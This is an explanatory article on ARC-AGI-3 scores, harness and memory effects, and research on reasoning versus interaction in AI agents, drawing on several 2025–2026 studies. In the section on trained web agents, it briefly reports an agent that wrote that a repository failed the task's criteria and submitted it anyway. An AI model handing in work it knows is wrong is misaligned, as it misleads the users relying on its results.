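OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cited the 99.9% score as evidence that the model had saturated the benchmark. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the score came from a system combining the model with a harness, whereas OpenAI sells the model. It pointed out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in one harness than with maximum reasoning in the other.

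The objection is right that a score belongs to a model and a harness together, but it is less convincing about where the ability came from. Retained reasoning and compaction only store and shorten text. They add no information about the games, such as what a key does, so GPT-5.6 Sol must have made the extra discoveries itself. In the official harness, it either lost those discoveries or never got far enough to make them. The human testers could also remember their thinking from one move to the next.

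ARC Prize's better argument for the Standard harness is that it lets a model write down anything, so a model that fails there has misjudged what it would need later. That judgement is part of working with incomplete information, so a model that does well only when all its earlier reasoning is kept has a real limitation, even if better notes would fix it. Some models judge this well. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports from the foundation's December results that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in the Standard harness, the best of any model.

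The adapter score is the better guide to how an agent will perform in a product that keeps its reasoning, as Codex does, while the Standard score better reflects how a model performs when it has to manage its own memory. Neither score is a reliable guide to performance in a harness that drops reasoning without inviting the model to take notes, and a model could easily do worse there than in either of these setups.

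The case that the harness supplies the ability is much stronger when the harness directs the investigation. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes Schema, a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything seen so far and plan with it. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Schema reached 99% on the public games. Opus 4.8 alone had scored 4.9% on the same games in the official harness. But Schema's designers had decided how the model should investigate, and making that decision is a large part of what ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test.

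Second attempts also helped produce the 99% score. Opus 4.8 played every game first, Fable 5 replayed the games on which Opus 4.8 scored below 80, and Zeng and colleagues kept the better result for each game. An agent playing a game for the first time would not have this advantage. Even without second attempts, scores on the public games are weak evidence. To show this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on all of them by replaying recorded human moves.

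Several other teams report similar public scores on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, using systems that check their understanding of a game's rules before relying on it. Retrodict, which scored 99.9% for $654, acts on a new rule only if the rule reproduces the game's recorded history. baseline1, which scored 99.0% for $400, writes a program of the game's rules, verifies it and then plans with it. These checks address the failures in the replays. If Opus 4.7 had been required to check its teleporting theory against every earlier click, it might have discovered the error before the second level.

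Retrodict and baseline1 date from July 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra was building such tools itself. ARC Prize also ran it in a harness called PRO-LONG, which gave it a place to run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what it saw. *ARC-AGI-3* had predicted that general ideas from outside harnesses would end up inside developers' own models. Chain of thought similarly began as a prompting method and became a trained behaviour.

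An agent can also keep its memory in ordinary files. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) presents an agent that uses the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and runs on one graphics processor without internet access. The agent tests ideas about a game in short batches of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files. These files remain available when the model's context fills up and restarts. The agent scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's 2026 competition. Frieder credits many design and training choices together, so the score does not show how much the files contributed.

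Saving the ideas that an agent has ruled out seems especially useful. Opus 4.8 went through five contradictory theories on a single level. A longer memory could help such an agent avoid returning to failed theories, but it could also preserve an untested theory that is wrong. Opus 4.7 had trouble with the teleporting click because it carried forward a mistaken belief. Keeping earlier reasoning therefore helps a model that keeps starting over more than it helps one that is confident in a wrong theory.

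### Better memory and better models

GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% is usually compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW notes that the two scores come from different harnesses as well as different models. The comparisons below change one thing at a time.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Games | Score before (%) | Score after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | GPT-5.6 Sol | public | 13.3 | 38.3 |
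| Memory | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | semi-private | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Memory | Gemini 4 Argon | semi-private | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Memory | GPT-6.2 Astra | semi-private | 70.3 | 100 |
| Model, GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness, maximum effort | semi-private | 7.8 | 62.7 |
| Model, GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard harness | semi-private | 62.7 | 70.3 |

The figures for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra are from Faisal's report. They show that memory helps models from more than one developer, since Google's model gained almost 48 points from its own adapter.

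The score rose by about 91 points from GPT-5.6 Sol in the Standard harness to GPT-6 Astra with the adapter, both at maximum effort. More than half of the rise came from the change of model, whether we change the model or memory first. If we change the model first, the new model accounts for 55 points and memory for 36. If we change memory first, memory probably accounts for at most 30 points and the new model for at least 60. We have to estimate this second split because GPT-5.6 Sol has no semi-private score with better memory. The semi-private games are harder than the public ones, so it would probably have scored no more than the 38.3% it got on the public games with better memory.

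Claude's scores in the official harness fit this. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% at the start of June 2026. Less than two months later, Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, which the researchers had not seen a model do before. Astra's notation seems to take this approach further.

Some of the improvement between models could still come from better memory, because a newer model may write better notes. Some could also come from training on similar games. ARC Prize believes that this happened, deliberately or not, with its two older benchmarks. A Gemini 3 model solving one of their puzzles used ARC-AGI's standard code for matching numbers to colours, although its prompt neither gave the code nor mentioned ARC-AGI. The semi-private games deliberately differ from the public ones, which makes such training less useful,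 but developers can still generate many similar games.

ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that runs to 20 November 2026, shows the latest scores close to the maximum, with GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The list doesn't name the harness for each score. Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in the Standard harness, so its higher score presumably comes from an adapter. GPT-5.6's 7.8%, in the same list, is a Standard score. Comparing scores across the list therefore exaggerates how quickly the models themselves improved.

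Many current models on the same list still do very badly. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, which consists of static puzzles, and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. A DeepSeek V4.1 Flash model from October scored 78.1% and 5.8%. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the puzzles and games differ and the squared score penalizes slow play. Still, these models can clearly work out hidden rules from a page of examples, but they mostly fail when they have to produce the examples themselves by playing.

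### What success in these games leaves open

ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the model impressive but says the key unknown is how robust its symbolic models are. He expects it to have many problems on open-ended tasks.

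Several features of the games make gathering information easier than elsewhere. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so one clean test can rule out a theory, but a single lucky reading could mislead an agent in Karim and Keon's simulated laboratory. Players also get a signal when they finish a level, which the searches of JafariRaviz and colleagues lacked. There is usually an undo key as well, and a wrong move wastes little more than an action.

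The score also leaves out the cost of reasoning. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Spending that much on reasoning may be worth it to avoid an unnecessary test that is expensive or risky, as in medicine, but it would not be worth it when tests are cheap and safe.

Perhaps most importantly, a game without instructions makes it obvious that information is missing, whereas the records in Tang and colleagues' planning tasks looked complete. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.4% on ARC-AGI-3, but most of its first plans in the planning tasks were unworkable.

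## Longer reasoning or more interaction

In the ride-planning task, a model could reason about the records for an hour without learning that vehicle 1's deadline had changed, because only the operator knows. Some researchers conclude from cases like this that agents should use extra test-time compute to take more actions and observe more results, which is called interaction scaling, rather than to reason longer. Their argument is correct, but it doesn't establish how much an agent should think before it acts.

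### Why reasoning cannot supply a missing fact

The argument has five steps:

1. A model computes its chain of thought from its weights, the text it has received so far and the random numbers that help to select each token.
2. The random numbers are unrelated to the hidden state of the environment.
3. So for anyone who already has the weights and the text, the chain of thought contains no further information about the hidden state.
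4. The result of an action can depend on the hidden state, so it can contain such information.
5. A fact that the weights and the text leave open can therefore come only from a new observation.

An agent usually has to act to get that observation, though sometimes a user volunteers it.

Conditional mutual information makes the third step exact. Let $S$ be the hidden state, $X$ everything the model has observed and $C$ its chain of thought, with the weights fixed. The number of bits that $C$ reveals about $S$, on average, to someone who already knows $X$ is

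$$I(S;C\mid X)=\sum_{x}P(x)\sum_{s,c}P(s,c\mid x)\,\log_2\frac{P(s,c\mid x)}{P(s\mid x)\,P(c\mid x)}$$

Once $X$ is known, $C$ varies only with the random numbers, which don't depend on $S$. So $P(s,c\mid x)$ equals $P(s\mid x)\,P(c\mid x)$, every logarithm is zero, and $I(S;C\mid X)=0$. If we replace $C$ with the result of an action, the same quantity is the action's information gain, which is positive whenever the probabilities of the results depend on $S$.

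A model's weights may hold a lot of relevant knowledge, such as how often circuit breakers fail. In the formula, this knowledge is part of what the model already has.

In *Probe Before You Preach*, Xu and Yu (2026) state the result for a tutor who has to work out why a pupil made a mistake. Suppose a pupil writes that (−2)² = −4. The pupil may have squared 2 and then put the minus sign back, or may have multiplied −2 by 2. If these are the only explanations and are equally likely, nobody can name the right one from this answer more than half the time, even a model that writes 10,000 tokens about it. One more question, such as (−3)², can separate them, because the sign mistake gives −9 and the multiplication mistake gives −6. The tutor has to choose the question with care, since on (−2)³ a pupil with the sign mistake would write −8, which is correct.

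### What reasoning can still do

This result describes an ideal reasoner, one that has already drawn every conclusion its information allows. Real models have not. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an intercepted message in code. By the ordinary definition, the coded message has as much information about the sender's plans as the decoded one, since unlimited computation could turn one into the other. To a reader who can't break the code, it is useless. They define usable information as

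$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to S)=H_{\mathcal V}(S)-H_{\mathcal V}(S\mid X)$$

where $\mathcal V$ is the set of prediction methods available to the observer, and $H_{\mathcal V}$ is the lowest uncertainty about $S$ that any of those methods can achieve, without $X$ or with it. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information, and processing $X$ can never increase it. If $\mathcal V$ is limited, decoding the message can raise it from about zero.

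More recently, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made a similar point in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* with AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play from the rules of its games, without human examples. Classical information theory implies that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, which they consider wrong.

Language models use a type of layered network called a transformer. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), information can travel only one step per layer in a single pass through the network. Writing a token and reading it back adds more steps, so a transformer that writes enough intermediate tokens can solve problems that no single pass can.

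The pump shows how the two kinds of uncertainty fit together. Let $b(s)$ be the belief that an ideal reasoner would hold, given everything the model has seen, and $q(s)$ the belief the model actually holds. The model's expected surprise on learning the truth is

$$-\sum_s b(s)\log_2 q(s)=H(b)+\sum_s b(s)\log_2\frac{b(s)}{q(s)}$$

The entropy $H(b)$ measures the uncertainty that remains given the evidence, and only new observations can be expected to reduce it. The other term measures the extra surprise from drawing the wrong conclusions from that evidence, and reasoning can reduce it to zero. Suppose the four faults are equally likely, but the model hastily assigns 70% probability to the motor and 10% to each of the others. Its expected surprise is 2.62 bits, of which 2 come from the evidence and 0.62 from the bad estimate. Careful reasoning can lower the total to 2 bits at best. A reading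 after the float switch would then lower it to 1 bit.

Reasoning also affects what a model observes next, and much of its value to an agent comes from this. In a guessing game, reasoning can't reveal the hidden number, but it can lead a model to halve the possibilities instead of guessing them one at a time. The argument leaves out this benefit by presenting reasoning and observation as rival sources of information.

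It does establish a limit. If two possible states of the world fit everything the model has seen but require different final actions, no chain of thought can make the model reliably right in both. But this does not show that any particular model has reached the limit, or that more actions will help. An agent can waste its actions, as the models in JafariRaviz and colleagues' study did when they gained little from larger query budgets.

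An agent can also make useful observations without changing the environment. Some agents use a model of the environment to predict the results of several actions before taking one. This is still reasoning, with the same limit. The system in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) avoids this limit by having the simulator check the real environment, without altering it, whenever its prediction of an action's result is uncertain.

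### Making web agents continue

Whether an agent should use its next thousand tokens to think or to act depends on the model and the task. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai et al., 2025) tested this with Gemma 3 12B, a small open Google model, on 62 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites that includes a shop, a forum and a map service. The agent could take up to 30 actions per task, such as clicking, typing or going back, although most tasks need only about six.

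Researchers made the agent interact for longer by telling it to pause, check the page and think again after it declared the task finished. It changed its action in about a quarter of cases. One agent had stopped when the right address appeared on the screen, but after checking, it identified the task as changing the address and continued.

They compared this with two ways of spending more computation on each action. In one, they added phrases such as "Wait, let me think deeper" before the agent could act. In the other, the agent proposed several actions and took the most common one. The table shows the results of applying each method once.

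| Method | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Acting without a chain of thought | 14.8 |
| Chain of thought | 23.8 |
| Chain of thought, longer before each action | 24.8 |
| Chain of thought, vote on each action | 25.0 |
| Chain of thought, check again at the end | 26.1 |
| Chain of thought, check again and vote | 27.4 |

With repeated checks, the success rate rose to at least 28%. Longer thinking levelled off at around 26% for the same total number of tokens, and voting used the most tokens and gained little. When longer thinking changed an action, it mostly reordered the steps of the plan and seldom corrected an error.

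These differences are small. One task is worth 1.6 points, so a single extra check beat voting by less than one task on average over three runs. Having a chain of thought at all gave by far the largest gain in the table, nine points. The extra check combines interaction with reasoning, because the agent is prompted to think more as well as to look at the page again. In one example, the agent reconsidered a driving time of 30 minutes, decided that it seemed plausible and kept its answer. The check happens only at the end of an attempt, so it mainly helps agents that stop too soon. Too many checks confused the agent and led it to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

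Shen and colleagues therefore trained the agent to use extra actions. In each round, it attempted a large set of tasks, and training made the actions in its successful attempts more probable. The horizon, the maximum number of actions per attempt, was difficult to choose. With a horizon of 5, the agent learned quickly but then got worse, and it often stopped early even when it was later allowed 30 actions. With a horizon of 20, it learned slowly because successful attempts could include pointless clicks, which training also reinforced.

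Their solution, called TTI, lengthens the horizon during training. In round $i$ of the initial experiments, the limit was

$$h_i=\min(10i,\ 30)$$

so it went from 10 to 20 to 30 and stayed there. The agent first learned to finish simple tasks, then had room to search and backtrack. This schedule reached 32.3% on the 62 tasks, against 29.5% for one that added a single action per round. They then trained on much larger sets of generated tasks and tested the agents on all of WebArena and on WebVoyager, which uses real websites.

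| Training of Gemma 3 12B | WebVoyager, 427 tasks (%) | WebArena, 812 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 18.3 |
| Horizon fixed at 10 | 59.1 | 23.8 |
| Horizon fixed at 30 | 45.2 | 19.0 |
| Horizon growing from 10 to 30 | 64.8 | 26.1 |

The agent allowed 30 actions from the start of training did worse on WebVoyager than the untrained model. It had started exploring aimlessly, so allowing more actions hurt performance until the agent had learned how to use them.

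The benefit also varied between sites. On a recipe site, success rose from 26% to 57%. One task there was to find the baking temperature for an apple pie recipe with enough good reviews. The trained agent abandoned one recipe because of a pop-up it couldn't close, found no temperature in the next, and returned to the list for a third. Earlier in training, it kept retrying the first recipe. On GitHub, success fell from 55% to 45%, partly because the agent left to use a search engine when the site's own filters would have worked better. Each site had only about 33 tasks, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

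As the agent learned to take more actions, it wrote less before each one. Shen and colleagues suggest this may prevent overthinking, but it may also have a drawback. For a task that required a repository created in 2022, the agent found one from 2021, wrote that it didn't meet the criteria and submitted it anyway. They think longer reasoning might help in such cases, and in the published version of the paper they call interaction scaling "complementary" to computation used for each action.

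A small model from 2025 produced these scores. The benchmark *EdgeBench* (2026) measures how an agent's best result improves with the time it spends in an executable environment, and fits the improvement with curves that level off.

### The same token budget for code

Li and Shi (2026) argue explicitly in *Interaction Scaling* that both reasoning and repeated sampling are limited by the information a model already has. A model that rereads its own work gets no new facts, and a model that writes many programs can only choose among the ones it writes. They predicted that performance with either method would level off at a point that interaction could exceed.

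In a test of this, Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, had a fixed number of tokens for each of 15 hard programming tasks. In the sampling method, the model wrote several programs, and the best was chosen using the same tests that determined the final score. This is the most favourable form of sampling, because the selection is never wrong.

In the interactive method, one model played two roles in a loop, with different instructions for each. The "proposer" wrote a program, and the harness ran the tests. The "reviewer" turned any failures into a list of defects, which the proposer used to revise the program. The loop stopped when every test passed or after a set number of rounds, and kept the best version. Li and Shi also tried a single agent that received the test results without a separate reviewer.

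| Programs that passed all tests (%) | 1,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | 60.0 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Many samples, best one kept | 80.0 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| Single agent with test results | 57.8 | 93.3 | 97.8 |
| Proposer and reviewer | 62.2 | 91.1 | 100 |

With 20,000 tokens, the proposer and reviewer solved every task in all three runs. The single agent did nearly as well, so almost all of the gain must come from the test results, though having a separate reviewer reduced token use by about 28%. With only 1,000 tokens, sampling was clearly better than interaction, presumably because there was little room for revision.

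The plateau in reasoning is less certain than the table suggests. Li and Shi ran that method only once, and when they allowed a larger share of the tokens for thinking, it solved 13 of the 15 tasks. The proposer and reviewer solved 14 in the comparable run, using about a third fewer tokens. The proposer-reviewer loop also raised GPT-5 from 80% to 100% and Qwen3-235B from 71% to 93%, so its benefit isn't limited to Claude.

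A more serious problem is that the same tests guided the revisions and determined the score. The interactive agent saw each failed test and its expected value, while the reasoning-only model saw neither. A program revised until it passes those tests may still fail others, so a second set of tests, hidden throughout, would have been a better measure.

It is also unclear whether the tests supplied missing information or pointed out mistakes the model could have found by itself. In one task, a program must compare version numbers, and the tests check how it orders pre-release versions. A public standard sets that order, and Claude Sonnet 4 had probably seen it in training. If so, the model already had the information but failed to apply it. Its plateau would then reflect weak self-checking, which a better reasoner could improve, rather than the limit in the argument. Li and Shi warn that the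 theorem limits information, not the quality of the result, and they base their case on the measurements.

### Feedback has to reach the flaw

An observation is useful only if it would have been different without the flaw. Li and Shi call this the coverage principle and tested it by changing only what the reviewer could see.

For code, a reviewer that only reread the program brought the number of solved tasks to 13 of 15. Adding a linter, which inspects source code without running it, left the number at 13 because the bugs appeared only when the program ran. Adding test results raised it to 14. A difference of one task means little, but the version with test results used about 2,600 tokens per task, compared with about 7,100 for the others.

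The result was clearer for slides, where typical defects are text that runs off the edge and boxes that overlap. One reviewer, a vision model, looked at a screenshot that cut off anything outside the frame. It could not detect the overflow, and its suggestions left the slides with more defects than before. A program that measured the position of every element cut defects by 73%, from 1.25 per slide deck to 0.33. On a separate set of 15 technical figures, the vision model rated 14 as perfect, although only three were free of layout defects.

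The measuring program both guided the corrections and counted the remaining defects, so some improvement was guaranteed. Revision alone was not enough, though, because revising with the vision reviewer did not improve the same count. Li and Shi have not yet checked whether people prefer the corrected slides.

The same principle applies to the pump. A technician who measures the voltage at the breaker for the third time is interacting with the environment, but the reading can't show whether the cable is broken or the motor has failed.

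### When the first guess is already good

Feedback did not improve Li and Shi's research reports, because 98% of the facts were right at the first attempt. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar but broader pattern in forecasts about science. It tested 11 models from 2025 on questions such as which of four new papers will be cited most, or which field a professor will work in next. The models either answered immediately or worked as agents that could search and analyse a folder of older records offline.

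With up to 50 messages, the agents raised accuracy on the questions about professors from almost zero to about two-thirds. They gained about ten points on citations and very little on predicting which papers would win awards. Direct answers were already nearly perfect at predicting benchmark scores. Ye and colleagues conclude that interaction serves mainly as "an error-recovery mechanism", which helps when the first guess is poor but is unreliable when that guess is good.

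This is partly because a model that is usually right has little room to improve. But interaction doesn't always help when the first guess is poor. The award questions were among the hardest, yet looking through the records barely helped, plausibly because the folder contained each professor's earlier publications, which strongly suggest a field, but nothing about what this year's award committees thought. If so, interaction helped where the model lacked a fact that the environment contained, as expected from the argument from information.

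Allowing more messages raised accuracy for every model, but often only up to a point.

| Accuracy (%) | 15 messages | 30 messages | 50 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27 | 45 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 56 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 28 | 41 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18 | 39 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 26 | 31 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's 3% is far below what guessing would score on questions that mostly offer a few choices, so the model probably ran out of messages before answering. Part of the early gain therefore comes from having enough messages to finish, and does not show that the agents found better evidence. Between 30 and 50 messages, the scores of six of the 11 models changed by two points or less.

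Ye and colleagues had a language model classify 1,759 of the runs. In 29%, the agent used up its messages without finishing, and over half of these runs involved loops of repeated searches or debugging. Among the runs that finished with a wrong answer, 38% failed mainly because of a reasoning error and 36% because of trouble with searching or tools. More messages would do little for an agent that has the right record but misinterprets it. The agents also often used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as a direct answer.

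### Whether the model can use the feedback

An agent that receives a correct and relevant reply still has to act on it. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, pairing 13 open models with one another as students and teachers. The student attempts a problem. If a checker finds the answer wrong, the teacher comments on the attempt and the student tries again, up to ten times in all. In the main experiment, the teacher could not see the correct answer, but for programming and grid puzzles it could see a report on what had failed.

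Ten attempts would probably solve more problems than one even without comments, so Cupiał and colleagues also had students retry alone and comment on their own work. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within ten attempts, with the gain over the first attempt in brackets.

| Task | Retrying alone | Own comments | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 43.9 (+20.7) | 48.6 (+24.7) | 60.5 (+36.9) |
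| Competitive programming | 52.8 (+17.8) | 57.0 (+23.8) | 68.7 (+35.1) |
| Linguistic puzzles | 12.0 (+7.6) | 12.6 (+9.1) | 21.6 (+17.6) |
| ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles | 18.2 (+11.6) | 26.9 (+17.1) | 33.2 (+23.1) |

Retrying alone produced about half the gain that students made with their best teacher. Comparing one attempt with ten rounds of feedback therefore greatly overstates how much the feedback contributed. The first five attempts accounted for 71% to 87% of the improvement.

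The choice of student explained 77% to 97% of the variation in gains between pairs, depending on the task, and the choice of teacher explained 1% to 12%. Cupiał and colleagues conclude that the ability to act on feedback is a central bottleneck. The student did matter most, but these figures probably overstate the role of skill with feedback, because the gains include what the student would have achieved by retrying alone. The students also ranged from 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, and with a narrower range, the choice of teacher would explain more of the variation. For any one student, the best teacher still added 10 to 17 points over retrying alone.

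Models that were better at solving problems weren't always better at using comments or at teaching. GPT-OSS-120B solved more problems than Gemma 4 31B on the first attempt in three of the four tasks, but Gemma usually improved more and finished ahead. In 29% to 41% of comparisons between teachers, the one that was worse at the task got better results from the student.

In a smaller experiment with Gemma 4 models, Cupiał and colleagues gave some teachers the correct answer and told them not to reveal it. This raised the students' success within ten attempts from 20% to 46% on the linguistic puzzles, but only from 36% to 41% on the grid puzzles, and the benefit in mathematics was also modest. All of these tasks are static, so an ideal student would need no teacher. The teachers' comments helped by giving students conclusions they had failed to draw from facts they already had.

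## Training models when to reason and what to look for

Besides improving prompts and harnesses, developers can train the model to look for information it lacks and to reason only when reasoning helps. Training on static problems can't teach this. On a mathematics problem, the model can only keep reasoning or answer, so it is never rewarded for stopping to look something up.

Interactive tasks can reward looking things up, but they make it hard to tell which step deserves credit for a result. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. The algorithm in *DeepSeek-R1* gives every token of an attempt the same advantage, which is +1.73 for a success and −0.58 for a failure if 4 of 16 attempts succeed. Suppose the attempts are diagnoses of the pump. In one success, the agent measures 230 volts after the float switch, needlessly checks the breaker, then finds the fault with a reading at the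 motor's terminals. The needless check gets +1.73. In one failure, the agent takes the same excellent first reading but then guesses wrongly between the cable and the motor, so the excellent reading gets −0.58.

Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *ECHO*, put a number on what this loses. Let $A_t$ be the true advantage of the action at turn $t$, given what the agent believed at the time, and $G$ the total reward of the attempt. For any rule $\phi$ that estimates $A_t$ from $G$ alone, the smallest possible mean squared error is

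$$\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}\left[(\phi(G)-A_t)^2\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}(A_t\mid G)\right]$$

This is above zero whenever attempts with the same total reward contain better and worse decisions at that turn. Training on total reward can still work despite the theorem, because over enough attempts, useful readings appear in more successes than useless ones, and the errors partly cancel. But learning is slower and noisier than if each turn had its own score.

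Training can also go wrong even as the reward rises. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, trained small models on tasks such as MediQ, where a model questions a simulated patient before it answers a medical question. Training raised the score from 41% to 61%. When the researchers replaced all of the patient's replies with "Unknown", the untrained model lost 10.75 points and the trained one only 5.5, so the trained model scored higher but depended less on the patient's replies. It had also become more likely to stick to its first judgement.

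They attribute this to two skills that limit each other, asking informative questions and using the replies. An informative question earns a reward only if the model can use the reply, and a model that gets few informative replies has little chance to learn to use them. As evidence, they report that when a stronger method interpreted the replies to the same questions, the informativeness of the questions correlated much more closely with the reward.

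### Deleting reasoning to see whether it mattered

A plan written at turn 1 may be enough to choose the actions at turns 2, 3 and 4, in which case reasoning again at those turns adds nothing. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, use this idea to estimate the value of reasoning at one turn from its effect on later ones. Their method, RACE, starts with a successful attempt and works through it in order:

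1. Calculate how probable the model finds each action in the attempt, given all the text before it.
2. Keep the reasoning at the first turn. Delete the reasoning at the second, and recalculate the probability of that turn's action and of every later action.
3. If no action has become noticeably less probable, leave the reasoning out. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Do the same at each later turn, starting from the attempt as shortened so far.

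The measure is the average log-probability of an action's tokens. For an action $a$ with $M$ tokens, after the text $h$, it is

$$\ell(a\mid h)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\pi(a_m\mid h,a_{<m})$$

RACE accepts a deletion only if $\ell$ falls by no more than 0.001 for every action from that turn onwards, which means a typical token loses at most about 0.1% of its probability. A more direct test would have the model choose each action again without the reasoning. Cheng and colleagues did this for a sample and found that the model usually chose the same action again if that action's probability had barely fallen. Scoring existing text takes much less compute than generating new text, so they could repeat the probability check throughout training.

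Training has two stages. First, the small model Qwen3.5-9B imitates successful attempts by a larger model from which RACE has already removed the dispensable reasoning. Reinforcement learning follows, with eight attempts per task and a reward for success. In each success, RACE finds the turns $S_i$ where the reasoning was dispensable and leaves that reasoning out of the usual update, so success doesn't reinforce it. It also adds a term that teaches the model to end its reasoning at once on those turns:

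$$L=L_{\text{GRPO}}+\lambda L_{\text{close}},\qquad L_{\text{close}}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}\sum_{t\in S_i}\log\pi(e\mid x_i^{(t)})$$

Here $e$ is the token that ends the reasoning, $x_i^{(t)}$ is the shortened history of successful attempt $i$ before turn $t$, and $T$ is the total number of turns. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the task.

In one attempt in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science, the trained agent has to make violet paint in a room with cups of red, blue and yellow paint and an empty glass cup. The agent reasons at length, works out that it needs red and blue, and tries to pick up the red paint. The simulator rejects this and suggests pouring. The agent reasons again, more briefly, and pours the red paint into the glass cup. It then pours in the blue, mixes the two and selects the violet paint without further reasoning.

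In a simulated shop, the same kind of agent opened a product's page and its description without reasoning. It wrote a thought only when it couldn't tell from the description whether the chocolates were individually wrapped, and then it checked the list of features.

Cheng and colleagues tested RACE on ScienceWorld, the WebShop simulation, everyday tasks in simulated apps (AppWorld) and questions that require a search tool (DeepSearch). The table compares the RACE-trained model with the same model before training and after ordinary training, in which it learns from attempts with reasoning at every turn. Token counts cover only reasoning tokens and are per attempt.

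| Task | Untrained, success (%) | Always reasoning, success (%) | Tokens | RACE, success (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 18.5 | 74.6 | 2,073 | 73.3 | 1,403 |
| WebShop | 15.6 | 52.0 | 2,702 | 53.4 | 535 |
| AppWorld | 46.2 | 65.3 | 3,545 | 65.1 | 1,900 |
| DeepSearch | 29.3 | 35.8 | 2,163 | 35.0 | 822 |

RACE cut reasoning by 32% to 80% with almost no change in success, so it made the agents more efficient. The large improvements over the untrained model came from training in general.

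The experiments did not include an agent that never reasoned. The closest was a variant that kept the pressure to end reasoning early but still included the dispensable reasoning in the usual training update. On WebShop, it wrote 124 tokens per attempt and succeeded 46.0% of the time, about seven percentage points below the full method. On ScienceWorld, it wrote 609 tokens and succeeded 73.0% of the time, so the agent trained with the full method apparently still reasons more than it needs to there. On the other two tasks, the variant wrote more than the full method's agent and did worse.

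The agent skipped reasoning on 70% of turns in ScienceWorld but only 6% in DeepSearch, where it reduced its reasoning mostly by keeping it shorter. This may be because each search result changes what the agent should look for next, so earlier plans quickly go out of date.

RACE also detects only whether the reasoning supported the action the agent took, not whether the action was a good one. If an agent's reasoning leads it to take a pointless second reading at the breaker and the agent later succeeds, RACE may keep that reasoning, because the second reading would be less probable without it. And since RACE only deletes reasoning, it can't find the turns where more reasoning would have helped.

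### Planning every few steps

Cheng and colleagues found that reasoning at every turn was wasteful but harmless. An earlier experiment found that it could also lower the score. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, let an agent write a plan and keep it in view while acting. If $V(c,p)$ is the reward the agent can expect in situation $c$ with plan $p$, the benefit of replacing the old plan is

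$$A_{\text{plan}}(c)=\mathbb{E}\left[V(c,p_{\text{new}})-V(c,p_{\text{old}})\right]$$

The agent should replan only when the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. Replanning uses tokens and time, and an agent that keeps changing its plan may undo its own progress.

The main test environment was Crafter, a Minecraft-like survival game with 22 achievements. The untrained model was Llama-3.3-70B and the trained one was Llama-3.1-8B, both old models from Meta. The score is a fraction of the maximum.

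| Model | When it plans | Score | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, untrained | never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, untrained | every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, untrained | every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | when it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8B, imitation first | never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, imitation first | when it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

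Planning at every step used 69 times as many tokens as never planning and scored about the same. Planning every four steps did better than either, though by less than one achievement. In a second environment, where the agent must navigate a partly hidden network, the agent that always planned turned back most often, which fits the idea that constant planning makes behavior unstable. The best frequency varied, however. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the network task the more it planned, perhaps because the task was easy enough without a plan.

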